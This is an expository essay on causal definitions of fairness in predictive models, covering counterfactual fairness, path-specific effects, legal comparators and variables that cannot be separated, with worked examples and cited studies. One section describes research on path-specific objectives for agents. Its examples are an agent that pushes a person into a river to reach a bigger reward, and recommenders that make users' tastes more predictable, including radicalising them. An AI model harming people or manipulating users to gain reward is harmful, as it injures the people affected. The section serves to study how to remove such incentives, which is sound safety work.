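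The fair models' errors are 5 to 6 percent larger than the full model's, but some of that difference may not be a real loss of accuracy. Kusner and colleagues suspect that first-year grades are biased too, and a model that removes a bias will look inaccurate when judged against biased grades. Anthis and Veitch (2023) illustrate this in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, using census data to which they added a simulated protected attribute and errors in one group's labels. A counterfactually fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the data without the bias (82.0% against 80.3%).

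### The conflict with "all else equal"

Counterfactual fairness and an all-else-equal constraint can require opposite things. Let A be 0 or 1, and let

X = 2A + U,

where the background term U doesn't depend on A. Consider two possible scores:

| Score | A goes from 0 to 1, X stays fixed | A goes from 0 to 1, X follows |
|---|---|---|
| X | No change | Rises by 2 |
| X − 2A | Falls by 2 | No change |

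The score X satisfies the all-else-equal constraint and violates counterfactual fairness. The score X − 2A, which equals U, does the reverse.

Could some other score f(X, A) satisfy both? The all-else-equal constraint requires f(x, 0) = f(x, 1) for every x, so the score can depend only on X. Call it g(X). Counterfactual fairness then requires

g(u) = g(u + 2) for every u,

because switching A moves X by 2. Now add a monotonicity constraint on X. For any x between u and u + 2,

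g(u) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(u + 2) = g(u),

so g is constant between u and u + 2. If U can take any value, these intervals overlap and cover the whole line, which makes g constant everywhere. A monotone score that satisfies both constraints must therefore ignore X altogether.

Without monotonicity, other scores satisfy both constraints, but they are absurd. For example, the remainder when X is divided by 2 gives 1.9 to someone with an X of 3.9 and 0 to someone with an X of 4. The proof also uses inputs that may be impossible. If U only ranged from 0 to 1, X would lie between 0 and 1 in one group and between 2 and 3 in the other. No two real people would then have the same X but different A, so the all-else-equal constraint would not restrict the scores of possible inputs, and X − 2A would satisfy both constraints.

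The constraints conflict because they make different comparisons. Someone with A = 0 and U = 5 has the same X as someone with A = 1 and U = 3, so the all-else-equal constraint requires the same score for both. Counterfactual fairness compares the first person with herself if A were 1 and U were still 5.

In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars more, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggressiveness, and let X be the taste for red cars, with X = U + 2A and accidents equal to U. If the two groups are equally large and U has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from X alone rises by half a unit for each unit of X. Everyone with A = 1 is then rated one unit riskier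 than she would have been with A = 0. If the insurer also gives the model A, the best linear prediction is X − 2A, which equals U and is counterfactually fair. The model has to use race to be fair here, and a ban on using it would leave the unfair prediction in place.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses two college applicants with the same grades, one of whom has a disability that halves the time she can study. An all-else-equal constraint requires that they get the same score. Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, points out that a counterfactually fair score can use the grades each applicant would have had with and without the disability. If the disability never raises anyone's grades, the disabled applicant's grades are at least as good as the other's in both cases, so her score is at least as high.

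### When the attribute really affects the outcome

In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) argues that a model can be fair without being counterfactually fair. In one example, a transport department decides who gets a licence by predicting accident rates from people's driving ability. A severe visual impairment is a protected disability, and it reduces driving ability. The predictions would be different if a visually impaired applicant could see well, so they violate counterfactual fairness, but it seems fair to use them. An all-else-equal constraint gives the more sensible answer here, since the model's only input is driving ability.

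Beigang's alternative, causal relevance fairness, allows an attribute to affect the prediction, but no more than it affects the outcome. If the attribute doesn't affect the outcome, as in the red car example, the rule reduces to counterfactual fairness.

But an attribute can affect an outcome because of discrimination. Kusner and colleagues consider borrowers who default because prejudiced employers wouldn't hire them. The attribute then causes defaults, so Beigang's rule would let a lender lower these borrowers' scores, while counterfactual fairness wouldn't. However, counterfactual fairness can't treat this case differently from the driving licence case unless someone first decides that visual impairment shouldn't count as protected when issuing licences. Silva accepts this and says that the choice of protected attributes is a value judgement that the method takes as given.

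Silva also raises a more practical objection. If a business owner's customers are prejudiced, the business is more likely to fail, and a loan granted on a counterfactually fair score may leave the owner in debt. Silva answers that others should share the risk, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. That may be right, but a lender can't arrange it by changing its model.

### Is it just demographic parity?

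A much simpler standard, demographic parity, requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group. It needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two standards are nearly the same.

Half of the argument is that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If each person would get the same prediction in either group, and the background terms have the same distribution in both groups, then the predictions must too. Silva agrees for the basic version of counterfactual fairness, when the background terms are unrelated to the attribute.

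*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) re-examines graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Within departments the rates did not differ significantly, but women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. If sex influenced the choice of department and nothing hidden influenced both that choice and admission, counterfactual fairness would require equal overall rates. Berkeley would fail that requirement even if every department treated men and women identically. Kusner and colleagues therefore also suggest a version that blocks only the pathways judged unfair. But comparing applicants within a department can mislead if something hidden influences both the choice of department and admission.

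For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter take any model that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background term. A second model returns this term. Switching the attribute does not change the background term, so the second model is counterfactually fair. They call the causal model in this proof trivial and point out that they are free to choose it.

Silva objects that a background term must describe how the world works, and calling a model's output by that name doesn't make it one. Suppose test scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the model's prediction is just the score. The model satisfies demographic parity. If an applicant who scored 2 would also have scored 2 in the other group, the model treats her fairly. But if the scores people would get in the two groups have a correlation of only 0.5, her expected score in the other group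 is 1, and her prediction would probably have been different. Nobody ever has a score in both groups, so the data fit both cases equally well, and, as with defiers, even a perfect experiment couldn't tell them apart.

Silva's argument is stronger, because a lender can't choose how its applicants' lives would have gone. Rosenblatt and Witter's experiment also shows a difference between demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. They compared their version of Fair K with a benchmark that rescales each group's predictions to the same mean and spread. Both passed a test of demographic parity, and the benchmark's error was slightly smaller (0.919 against 0.936). But the two methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men in very different orders. Rosenblatt and Witter prefer the benchmark because it keeps everyone's original rank within their group. Demographic parity doesn't determine which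 ranking is right, whereas counterfactual fairness is meant to protect individuals.

Anthis and Veitch take a middle position, in which counterfactual fairness matches different group standards depending on how the bias arose. If race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them, counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity. If both the outcome and the attribute affect who ends up in the data, it matches equalised odds, under which people with the same actual outcome get the same predictions in both groups. If the other features and the attribute affect who ends up in the data, it matches calibration, under which people with the same prediction have the same outcomes in both groups.

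In their test of the second case, the fair model had a gap of only 0.2 percentage points in equalised odds but 13 points in demographic parity. So even the less disputed half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument can fail when the data are a biased selection of people. Anthis and Veitch's results are also limited, because Anthis and Veitch assume that the attribute and the outcome have no real causal connection, and that no effects cancel exactly, as they do in the score X − 2A.

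### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a college with limited places adopts such a standard. In its example, race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. Its stakeholders all want more students to graduate. Some also want more diversity, to varying degrees, while others are neutral about it.

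Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, all these stakeholders would prefer some other feasible policy to any given counterfactually fair one. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have dropped the constraint and had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

They also prove that in this example, the college must admit everyone with the same probability. To see why, suppose test scores are either high or low, and that high scorers in group 0 have the best chance of admission of anyone, 90%. In group 1, such an applicant might have scored high (with a probability of 70%, say) or low (30%). If p and q are the admission rates for high and low scorers in group 1, counterfactual fairness requires

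0.7p + 0.3q = 0.9.

Neither p nor q can exceed 0.9, so both must equal 0.9. Everyone in group 1 then has a 90% chance, and repeating the argument from group 1 shows that everyone in group 0 has the same chance. A college with places for a quarter of its applicants would have to hold a lottery that gave everyone a 25% chance. If the college also used age, and race didn't affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

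The argument doesn't apply if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, as A shifts X by 2. The college could then admit everyone whose X − 2A is above some cutoff. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. Predicting from a hidden quantity such as knowledge may not help either. A school can only estimate it from observed grades and scores, and if these would have changed unpredictably, so would the estimate.

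The claim about stakeholders covers only people who judge a policy by how many students graduate and how diverse the students are. Someone who values counterfactual fairness for its own sake could still prefer the fair policy. Silva adds that counterfactual fairness was designed for predictions, and that a college can weigh diversity and other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. This reply helps answer the objection from the first result, but not the one from the lottery. The averaging argument applies to any score calculated from race and test results, so a fair prediction would also have to be the same for everyone.

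### What the causal graph costs

All of this assumes somebody knows what the attribute affects. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, and the choice of graph can determine an audit's result. Valério and colleagues show this with simulated data in which models predict an outcome from two features. They used a program to infer causal graphs from 100 resampled versions of the data, then calculated how many people with a negative prediction would have had a positive one if their attribute had been 1 instead of 0.

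The program's answer for a logistic regression was 58%, with a range of 50% to 67% across graphs, when its only prior knowledge was that the attribute comes before both features. When an effect on X₁ was ruled out instead, the answer was 0.4%. With no prior knowledge, it was about 20%, with a range of 0 to 60%. The data and the type of model were the same each time.

The range was much narrower on real records of criminal defendants in Florida. Among white defendants whom one model predicted would not reoffend, about 42% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black, and this figure varied by less than one percentage point across graphs. But the range reflects only uncertainty about the graph. Valério and colleagues also assumed linear equations and no hidden common causes, and errors in these assumptions could change the figure by much more.

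An auditor who has only the causal graph, without equations, could try the test that Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) propose in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*. The auditor changes the attribute, deletes every feature it affects and runs the classifier on what remains. In their example, a married man with a doctorate has a 60% chance of a loan. To check whether being divorced would matter, they change his marital status, drop his income and work experience, which marital status can affect, and keep his sex, test score and degree. The classifier passes if the chance is still 60%. However, the second prediction uses less information than the first, so it could differ even if marital status had no influence on the classifier.

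Developers can also build a fair model without knowing the whole graph. Data often show which variables are directly linked but not which way the arrows point. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts features by whether they descend from the attribute in all, some or none of the graphs that fit the data. A model that uses only features from the last group is counterfactually fair whichever of these graphs is correct. Adding features that descend from the attribute in only some of the graphs may improve accuracy but could make the model unfair.

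Zuo and colleagues found that this uncertainty disappears if developers know that nothing else in the graph causes the attribute, which is plausible for race or sex. Developers can then choose features as well as if they knew the full graph. The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, so it doesn't cover two of Anthis and Veitch's three cases. It also helps only if some useful features are unaffected by the attribute. Kusner and colleagues thought the law school data had no such features, so even with a complete graph, the school would have had to estimate background terms, which also requires assumptions about the equations.

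## Which effects should follow and which should be held fixed?

When an attribute changes, an all-else-equal constraint holds every other feature fixed, while counterfactual fairness lets all the attribute's effects follow. Courts face the same choice in discrimination cases, where they compare the complainant with a comparator, a real or imagined person from another group. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of comparator. The ceteris paribus comparator matches the complainant on everything except the protected attribute. The mutatis mutandis comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments being made") has the features the complainant would have had without that attribute's effects.

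In their example, a university grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It turns down Clara, who has published 12 papers, and she complains of sex discrimination. The university also turned down Mike, who has published 12 papers too, so comparing her with him counts against her claim. But Clara is a mother, and parenthood tends to take more research time from women than from men. Vincent, who recently got tenure, has published 18 papers. If Clara would have published 18 without the extra burden, he is her mutatis mutandis comparator, and comparing her with him supports her claim.

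Mike's case shows that the university applied its rule evenly, and Vincent's case shows that the rule passes on a disadvantage that arose at home. Álvarez and Ruggieri don't say which comparator is right. They offer the adjusted one partly in reply to the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann, who objects that race shapes too much of a person's life for anyone to change race and nothing else.

### The two comparators on real data

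Álvarez and Ruggieri tried both comparators on the law school data from the counterfactual fairness experiment. They made up an admissions rule under which the school admits anyone for whom 0.6 times the grade average plus 0.4 times the LSAT score exceeds 20.8.

Their first method, situation testing, takes each non-white applicant and finds the 100 most similar non-white applicants and the 100 most similar white ones. If the school rejects more of the non-white group, the method counts a possible case of discrimination. The second method, which they had introduced in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), changes one step. It looks for white applicants who resemble what the complainant would have been like if she were white, according to a causal model. They tested for sex discrimination in the same way:

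| Attribute | Cases with "all else equal" | Cases with adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 64 (1.8% of non-white applicants) | 400 (11.4%) |
| Sex | 258 (2.7% of women) | 296 (3.1%) |

The causal model explains most of this pattern. It estimates that being non-white lowers an applicant's LSAT score by 4.64 points and her grade average by 0.22, so the school's rule scores a white version of her about 2 points higher. Being female lowers the LSAT score by only 0.61 points and raises the grade average by 0.13, so the rule scores a male version of a female applicant less than 0.2 points higher.

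Neither column counts proven discrimination. The rule does not use race or sex, so applicants with identical grades and LSAT scores always get the same answer. An exact all-else-equal test would therefore find no cases. The 64 cases must come from neighbours who are similar but not identical, and the 400 cases depend on the assumption that race causes the whole estimated gap in scores.

The choice of comparator also affects which kind of discrimination a test can find. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), a later version of the paper, looks for women who got a loan but would have been refused as men. In its simulated data, the all-else-equal test found some and the adjusted test found none. This is unsurprising, because in the paper's loan example the adjusted test compares a woman with a male version of herself who has a higher salary and more money in the bank.

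### Effects along chosen pathways

The ceteris paribus comparator holds all of a person's other features fixed, and the mutatis mutandis comparator adjusts every feature that the attribute affects. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) take a middle position, defining discrimination as an effect of the attribute along certain forbidden pathways. In one example, a construction firm knows each applicant's sex, number of children and result on a strength test. Sex shouldn't influence hiring directly or through the number of children, but it may through the strength test, because the work is physically demanding. For an accounting job, the pathway through the test would be forbidden too.

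A path-specific effect measures how much the outcome changes when a change in the attribute travels only along chosen pathways. To calculate it, one recomputes each variable from its causes, in causal order, using a cause's new value along the chosen pathways and its old value along all others.

Suppose the lender's customers are locals (N = 1) or immigrants (N = 0), and that

income = 4 + N + v

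debt = income + 2(1 − N) + u

score = 2 · income − debt,

where v and u are background terms. Immigrants earn one unit less than comparable locals. They also owe two units more at the same income, because earlier lenders charged them higher interest. A regulator permits the lender to consider income but forbids it to penalise immigrants for the extra interest. An immigrant with v = 1 and u = 0 has an income of 5 and a debt of 7, so she scores 3. If she were a local, her score would depend on which effects follow:

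| Effects that follow | Income | Debt | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Through interest only (forbidden) | 5 | 5 | 5 | +2 |
| Through income only (permitted) | 6 | 8 | 4 | +1 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 6 | +3 |

Let z(n) be her income with nationality n, and x(n, z) her debt with nationality n and income z. The forbidden effect is then

f(x(1, z(0)), z(0)) − f(x(0, z(0)), z(0)) = 5 − 3 = 2.

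The first term combines a local's debt charges with an immigrant's income. The score passes the all-else-equal test because it doesn't use nationality directly. Under counterfactual fairness, the whole 3-point difference is unfair, including the point that comes through income.

These two standards are the extreme cases of path-specific fairness. It is an all-else-equal constraint if it forbids only the direct arrow from the attribute to the score, and it becomes counterfactual fairness, as Nilforoshan and colleagues point out, if it forbids all pathways. A standard between these extremes also handles the driving licence case, because a transport department can permit the pathway from visual impairment through driving ability and forbid all others.

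Some definitions restrict only an average. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines the unfair effect as the average change over a population, so a model that took two points from half the immigrants and gave two points to the other half would have an unfair effect of zero.

### Removing the forbidden effect

Nabi and Shpitser fit a model to the data while keeping the average forbidden effect close to zero. To make predictions, they ignore a person's own values for the features involved in that effect and average over the values those features might take in a fair world. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this throws away useful information about the individual, and they correct the affected features instead. For the immigrant above, they would replace her debt of 7 with 5 and leave her income and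 her leaning towards borrowing as they are, which gives a corrected score of 5.

Both teams tested their methods by predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They forbade the direct effect of sex and all its effects through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times higher if her sex and marital status were what they would be for a man. Removing this effect cut accuracy from 82% to 72%.

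Chiappa and Gillam lost less accuracy, but they had to add a penalty during training. The background terms their method estimated still depended on sex, because the causal model didn't fit the data exactly. The penalty reduced this dependence by more than 99% for marital status and left an accuracy of 79.4%. With further training, accuracy fell to 74.0%, no better than a dummy classifier. The two teams' results aren't strictly comparable, because they measured fairness differently.

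Forbidding a pathway can reduce accuracy less than deleting the attribute does. Nabi and Shpitser also predicted reoffending among defendants in Florida, forbidding the direct effect of race but permitting its effect through prior convictions. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas dropping race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

### Business necessity and allowed variables

The law already distinguishes between pathways to some extent. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) connect the direct effect of an attribute with the US doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using the attribute itself in a decision. A second doctrine, disparate impact, covers neutral practices that harm a protected group, but employers and lenders can defend these as business necessities. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore divide the gap between two groups by causal mechanism and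 ask which parts a business necessity covers. They also prove that training a model to have no overall gap almost never makes the separate effects acceptable. For example, a direct penalty can remain if an advantage through another pathway offsets it.

The same idea connects demographic parity with predictive parity, under which people with the same prediction have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. The two standards usually conflict. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, treat them as ends of a spectrum, with demographic parity fitting cases where no pathway is a business necessity and predictive parity fitting cases where all are.

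Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, describe how a regulator could apply such a standard to a bank. The bank asks the regulator to treat certain variables, such as salary, as allowed, and must show a business necessity, for instance that it would have to stop lending if it couldn't consider salary. The system is fair if, for every applicant, changing the sensitive variables while holding the allowed variables at their actual values doesn't change the decision. The other variables may change as a result of the change in the sensitive ones.

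Allowing a variable can change whether a system counts as fair. Suppose all women have low salaries and all men high ones, and a bank approves anyone who has a high salary or asks for a small loan. A woman who asks for a large loan is refused, but as a man she would have had a high salary and got the loan, so the system counts as unfair. If salary is an allowed variable, the system counts as fair, because sex affects the decision only through salary.

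Allowing a variable can also make a fair system unfair. Chockler and Halpern add a variable for impulsivity, which is low for all women and high for all men, and also let the bank approve anyone with low impulsivity. The bank now approves everyone, so changing an applicant's sex makes no difference. But if the regulator allows salary, the test keeps a woman's salary low when it changes her sex. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the bank rejects her large loan.

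That verdict depends on an impossible input. No man in the example has a low salary, so the bank would never reject anyone. Chockler and Halpern suggest checking actual applicants instead of every combination of features, since 1,000 yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. This wouldn't solve the problem here, because the woman is a real applicant and only her male version is impossible.

### Agents that may not use part of the world as a means

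*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses path-specific effects to train agents, AI systems that choose actions to earn a reward. A system that recommends articles, for example, can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Its designers could try to reward it for encouraging good tastes, but they would have to define good tastes. Farquhar and colleagues call users' tastes a delicate part of the world, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They want to remove the agent's incentive to influence those tastes.

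The designers first choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent took it. They then evaluate every other action as if the delicate part still developed that way, while the rest of the world responds to the action. If a is the action, d the default and Z(d) the delicate part under the default, the agent maximises

U(a, Z(d))

instead of the ordinary reward U(a, Z(a)). As in the loan example, one part of the calculation uses the new value and another part uses the old one.

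In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing her then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way. The calculation deliberately includes an impossible case, in which the person stays on the path even after being pushed into the river, so that the agent doesn't count any benefit of pushing her.

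*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal pathway leads from its decision through that outcome to its goal. A path-specific objective removes this pathway from what the agent maximises, but the pathway still exists in the world.

The agent can therefore still do harm by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river and then took the short way, which was now clear. It also has no incentive to pull her out, because the objective leaves out benefits to the delicate part as well as harms.

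In a simulation of article recommendations, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But the users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In their example, the articles a user finds most interesting are also radicalising. An agent that only maximises clicks would recommend them even if it had no incentive to change the user's views.

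### Who chooses the pathways?

A causal graph shows which pathways exist but not which are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser say that acceptability is a question for each domain, and *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), which extends their method to sequences of decisions, does not defend any particular choice. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that deciding which parts of the world are delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Even an illustrative choice can be contentious. Nabi and Shpitser permitted the pathway through prior convictions, but that pathway also carries discrimination if the police record more of one group's crimes than another's.

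One reply is that the other standards implicitly involve the same kind of choice. An all-else-equal constraint permits every indirect pathway, and counterfactual fairness permits none, so choosing either is also a value judgement. Chockler and Halpern would leave the decision to the regulator and let people challenge it in court. This seems right, though it means that a certificate of fairness is worth little if the list of allowed variables is poorly chosen.

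A lender could still adjust its list after someone complains. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that lenders publish a causal graph in advance, with each pathway marked as permitted or forbidden. Each decision comes with a signed record that refers to the published graph. Auditors calculate the share of applicants whose decision would change if a change in the attribute affected it only through forbidden pathways. When two experts independently marked the pathways for a credit model, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

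Publishing the graph stops a lender from changing its assumptions later but doesn't make the graph correct. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 loan applicants and built in direct discrimination by sex. With the correct graph, the audit found that 43.0% of decisions would change. When they left out the arrow from sex to the outcome, the figure fell to 1.2%, well below their limit of 5%. Adding an incorrect arrow changed the figure only slightly, to 44.5%, so an auditor who is unsure about an arrow should probably include it.

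### When data cannot determine the effect

Even with the correct graph, data may not determine a path-specific effect. Suppose the regulator lets nationality affect the score directly through income but not through the extra debt that comes with a higher income. To calculate the permitted effect, the lender has to combine the customer's income as a local with the debt she would have on her income as an immigrant. Nobody has both incomes at once, and an experiment that changed people's incomes would show each person's debt at only one of them. Farquhar and colleagues cite a general result that this problem arises whenever a variable affected by the change influences the outcome through both a chosen and an unchosen pathway. For their agents, this means experiments can't reveal the effects beyond a single time step.

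The lender can calculate an answer if it trusts its equations. If income is set to 6 in the score equation and 5 in the debt equation, the customer owes 7 and scores 12 − 7 = 5. Designers of simulated environments have more reason to trust their equations, because they wrote the ones the simulation runs on.

Hidden common causes create a similar difficulty, for which Nabi and Shpitser suggest three remedies. Researchers can measure the hidden variable or a good substitute for it. They can restrict the combined effect of a larger set of pathways, if the data determine that effect and the separate effects all have the same sign, so that they cannot cancel out. Or they can calculate a range for the forbidden effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the calculation works, which they call "redefining success". They think it is better to admit failure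 for now than to apply a correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

### Splitting a variable in two

The verdict also depends on how detailed the graph is. The lender's corrected score, which ignores the extra interest, is fair if the graph treats income as a single permitted variable. But suppose income consists of basic pay and a bonus, and the immigrant earns one unit less only because prejudiced managers give bonuses to locals. If the graph separates them, the regulator may permit basic pay and forbid the bonus. With a local's bonus and without the extra interest, she would have an income of 6 and a debt of 6, and would score 6. Her corrected score is still 5, so it is now unfair to her.

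*Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that Plečko and Bareinboim's framework can handle such cases, because it allows several variables between the attribute and the outcome and lets any of them be a business necessity. It recommends discussing the variables and their roles before calculating any measure of fairness. On this view, splitting income corrects a verdict based on too coarse a description. This argument is convincing for the bonus, but the splitting has no obvious stopping point. The regulator could also ask whether basic pay reflects prejudice in promotions, or whether those promotions reflect unequal schooling.

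Sometimes only a very detailed description reveals the problem. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a bank persuades the regulator to allow salary as an input and to let it convert all salaries into internal units. During the conversion, the bank replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then base its decisions entirely on sex while using only an allowed variable. To catch this, the regulator has to know how the bank computes each input from the original data.

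## What if the features cannot be separated even in thought?

To decide which effects should follow when an attribute changes, we have to assume that the attribute could change without the other features changing, at least in imagination. This isn't true of some features. A debt-to-income ratio, for example, can't change while debt and income both stay the same, and some philosophers and legal scholars think that race and sex can't be separated from other features either.

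### The 24-hour day

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, consider the hours a person spends in a day on work (W), exercise (E), sleep (S) and everything else (O). These must satisfy

W + E + S + O = 24.

The hours a person spends each day on work, sleep, exercise and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can work more without cutting back on at least one of the others. The effect of more work on health therefore can't be isolated from the effect of less sleep, less exercise or less time for other things. A causal diagram in which the person's decision causes all four variables would be misleading, because it implies that someone could set each one separately. Setting all four to 7, for instance, would require a 28-hour day.

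This isn't just a shortage of data. Suppose a health insurer's model scores a customer's day by

h = −W + 2E + 3S.

It looks as if an extra hour of work costs one point. Now add 5(W + E + S + O − 24), which is zero on every real day:

h′ = 4W + 7E + 8S + 5O − 120.

The two formulas give every possible day the same score, but in the second an extra hour of work adds 4 points, all else equal. With other multiples, work could have any effect. "The effect of more work alone" is therefore undefined, and a monotonicity constraint on W is empty, as the one on income was once the form listed debt and the ratio. Swaps do have the same effect in both formulas. Moving an hour from sleep to work lowers the score by 4, and moving an hour from exercise to work lowers it by 3.

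Janzing and Garrido Mejia also imagine a world whose state is a point that can never leave an ellipse, with coordinates x₁ and x₂. Suppose the ellipse is 4 wide and 2 high, centred at zero, and the point is at (0, 0.9). Someone can move x₁ to 0.5 without changing x₂. But if she moves x₁ to 1.8, x₂ has to fall to about 0.44 or less, because the ellipse is narrower there. If she meant to change x₁, it seems right to say that x₂ changed because x₁ did. But an observer who sees only that both coordinates changed can't tell which one she set.

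### Defining a change by an action

Intentions are a poor basis for a definition, since people don't always understand their own motives. Under the usual definition, an action is an intervention on x₁ if it affects other variables only through x₁, but we can't check this without already knowing what causes what.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting from a list of elementary actions, the basic steps by which someone can change the system, and working out the causal structure from those. For two variables, X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation.

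One of their examples involves a ratio. Some rabbits share a hutch, and the two variables are the total food they eat in a day and the food eaten per rabbit. The total always equals the amount per rabbit times the number of rabbits. If there is plenty of food, adding a rabbit raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, and giving the rabbits an appetizer raises both. By the definition, the amount per rabbit then causes the total. If food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, and providing more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

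The same approach gives the lender a usable rule. Nobody can change income while keeping debt and the debt-to-income ratio the same, but a customer can get a pay rise or take out a loan. Suppose for simplicity that a pay rise doesn't change her debt, and so lowers her ratio. The lender can then require that a pay rise never lower her score. This rule compares two possible inputs, and it rules out the model that recovered income by dividing debt by the ratio and then penalised it, which the all-else-equal constraint allowed. The insurer could likewise write rules about swaps, for example that moving an hour from work to sleep must never lower a health score.

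The list of elementary actions is hard to choose. In another example, players can turn red balls in an urn into blue ones and back, and can also add or remove red balls. Under the definition, the number of blue balls then causes the number of red ones. If players could add or remove blue balls instead, the causal direction would reverse, though the balls in the urn would be the same. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this dependence on context, and they leave open where the list comes from in general. This seems tolerable for a rule about people, because a lender usually knows what its customers can do.

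### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) add non-causal constraints to the usual structural equations and discard any solution that violates one. Their main example is cholesterol. Diet influences three kinds: low-density (LDL), which builds up plaque in the arteries; high-density (HDL), which helps clear it; and very low-density (VLDL), which raises levels of other harmful fats. Total cholesterol is by definition the sum of the three.

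Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120, an HDL of 50 and a VLDL of 30, so her total cholesterol is 200. The model allows any intervention on the three parts, and the total adjusts. It rules out setting all four numbers to values that don't add up. It also rules out setting the total to 220 while diet still determines the three parts, because they would still add up to 200. In both cases the equations have no solution, so every statement about what would happen under that intervention is vacuously true, as in the example of Nixon's button when two facts had to stay equal.

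To change the total, the modeller has to disconnect at least one part from its causal equation, so that it takes whatever value makes the sum right. For a total of 220, the possibilities with one part disconnected are:

| Disconnected part | LDL | HDL | VLDL | Plaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL | 140 | 50 | 30 | More |
| HDL | 120 | 70 | 30 | Less |
| VLDL | 120 | 50 | 50 | More |

So even the direction of the effect depends on how the total rises. If the modeller disconnects all three parts, the parts can take any values that add up to 220. Beckers and colleagues call this an ambiguous intervention, a term from Spirtes and Scheines. A statement about what would happen is then true only if it holds for every solution.

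A hospital could therefore require that its model's predicted risk never fall when LDL rises and HDL and VLDL stay the same. This is still an "all else equal" rule, but it lets total cholesterol rise with LDL, because the total can't stay the same when only LDL changes. The hospital should not set the same rule for total cholesterol, because a good model would break it whenever the rise came from HDL.

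### Is a job part of what sex is?

The ties among hours or kinds of cholesterol are uncontroversial, but it is much less clear whether a person's race or sex is tied to her other features in a similar way.

Lawyers and social scientists often define racial discrimination as an effect of race, meaning that the decision would have been different for an otherwise identical person of another race. An old objection is that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment the police stop him. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks researchers can get around this with audit studies, in which they present decision-makers with candidates who have the same credentials but different signs of race. Murphy did something similar in a 1984 television sketch, wearing white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.

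Her own objection is that this changes only the signs of race. She holds a constructivist view, on which race is a social status that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created over centuries. Skin colour and names matter because they mark that status. They also affect how people interpret everything else about a candidate, so a person judging two candidates who differ in these signs does not see them as otherwise identical.

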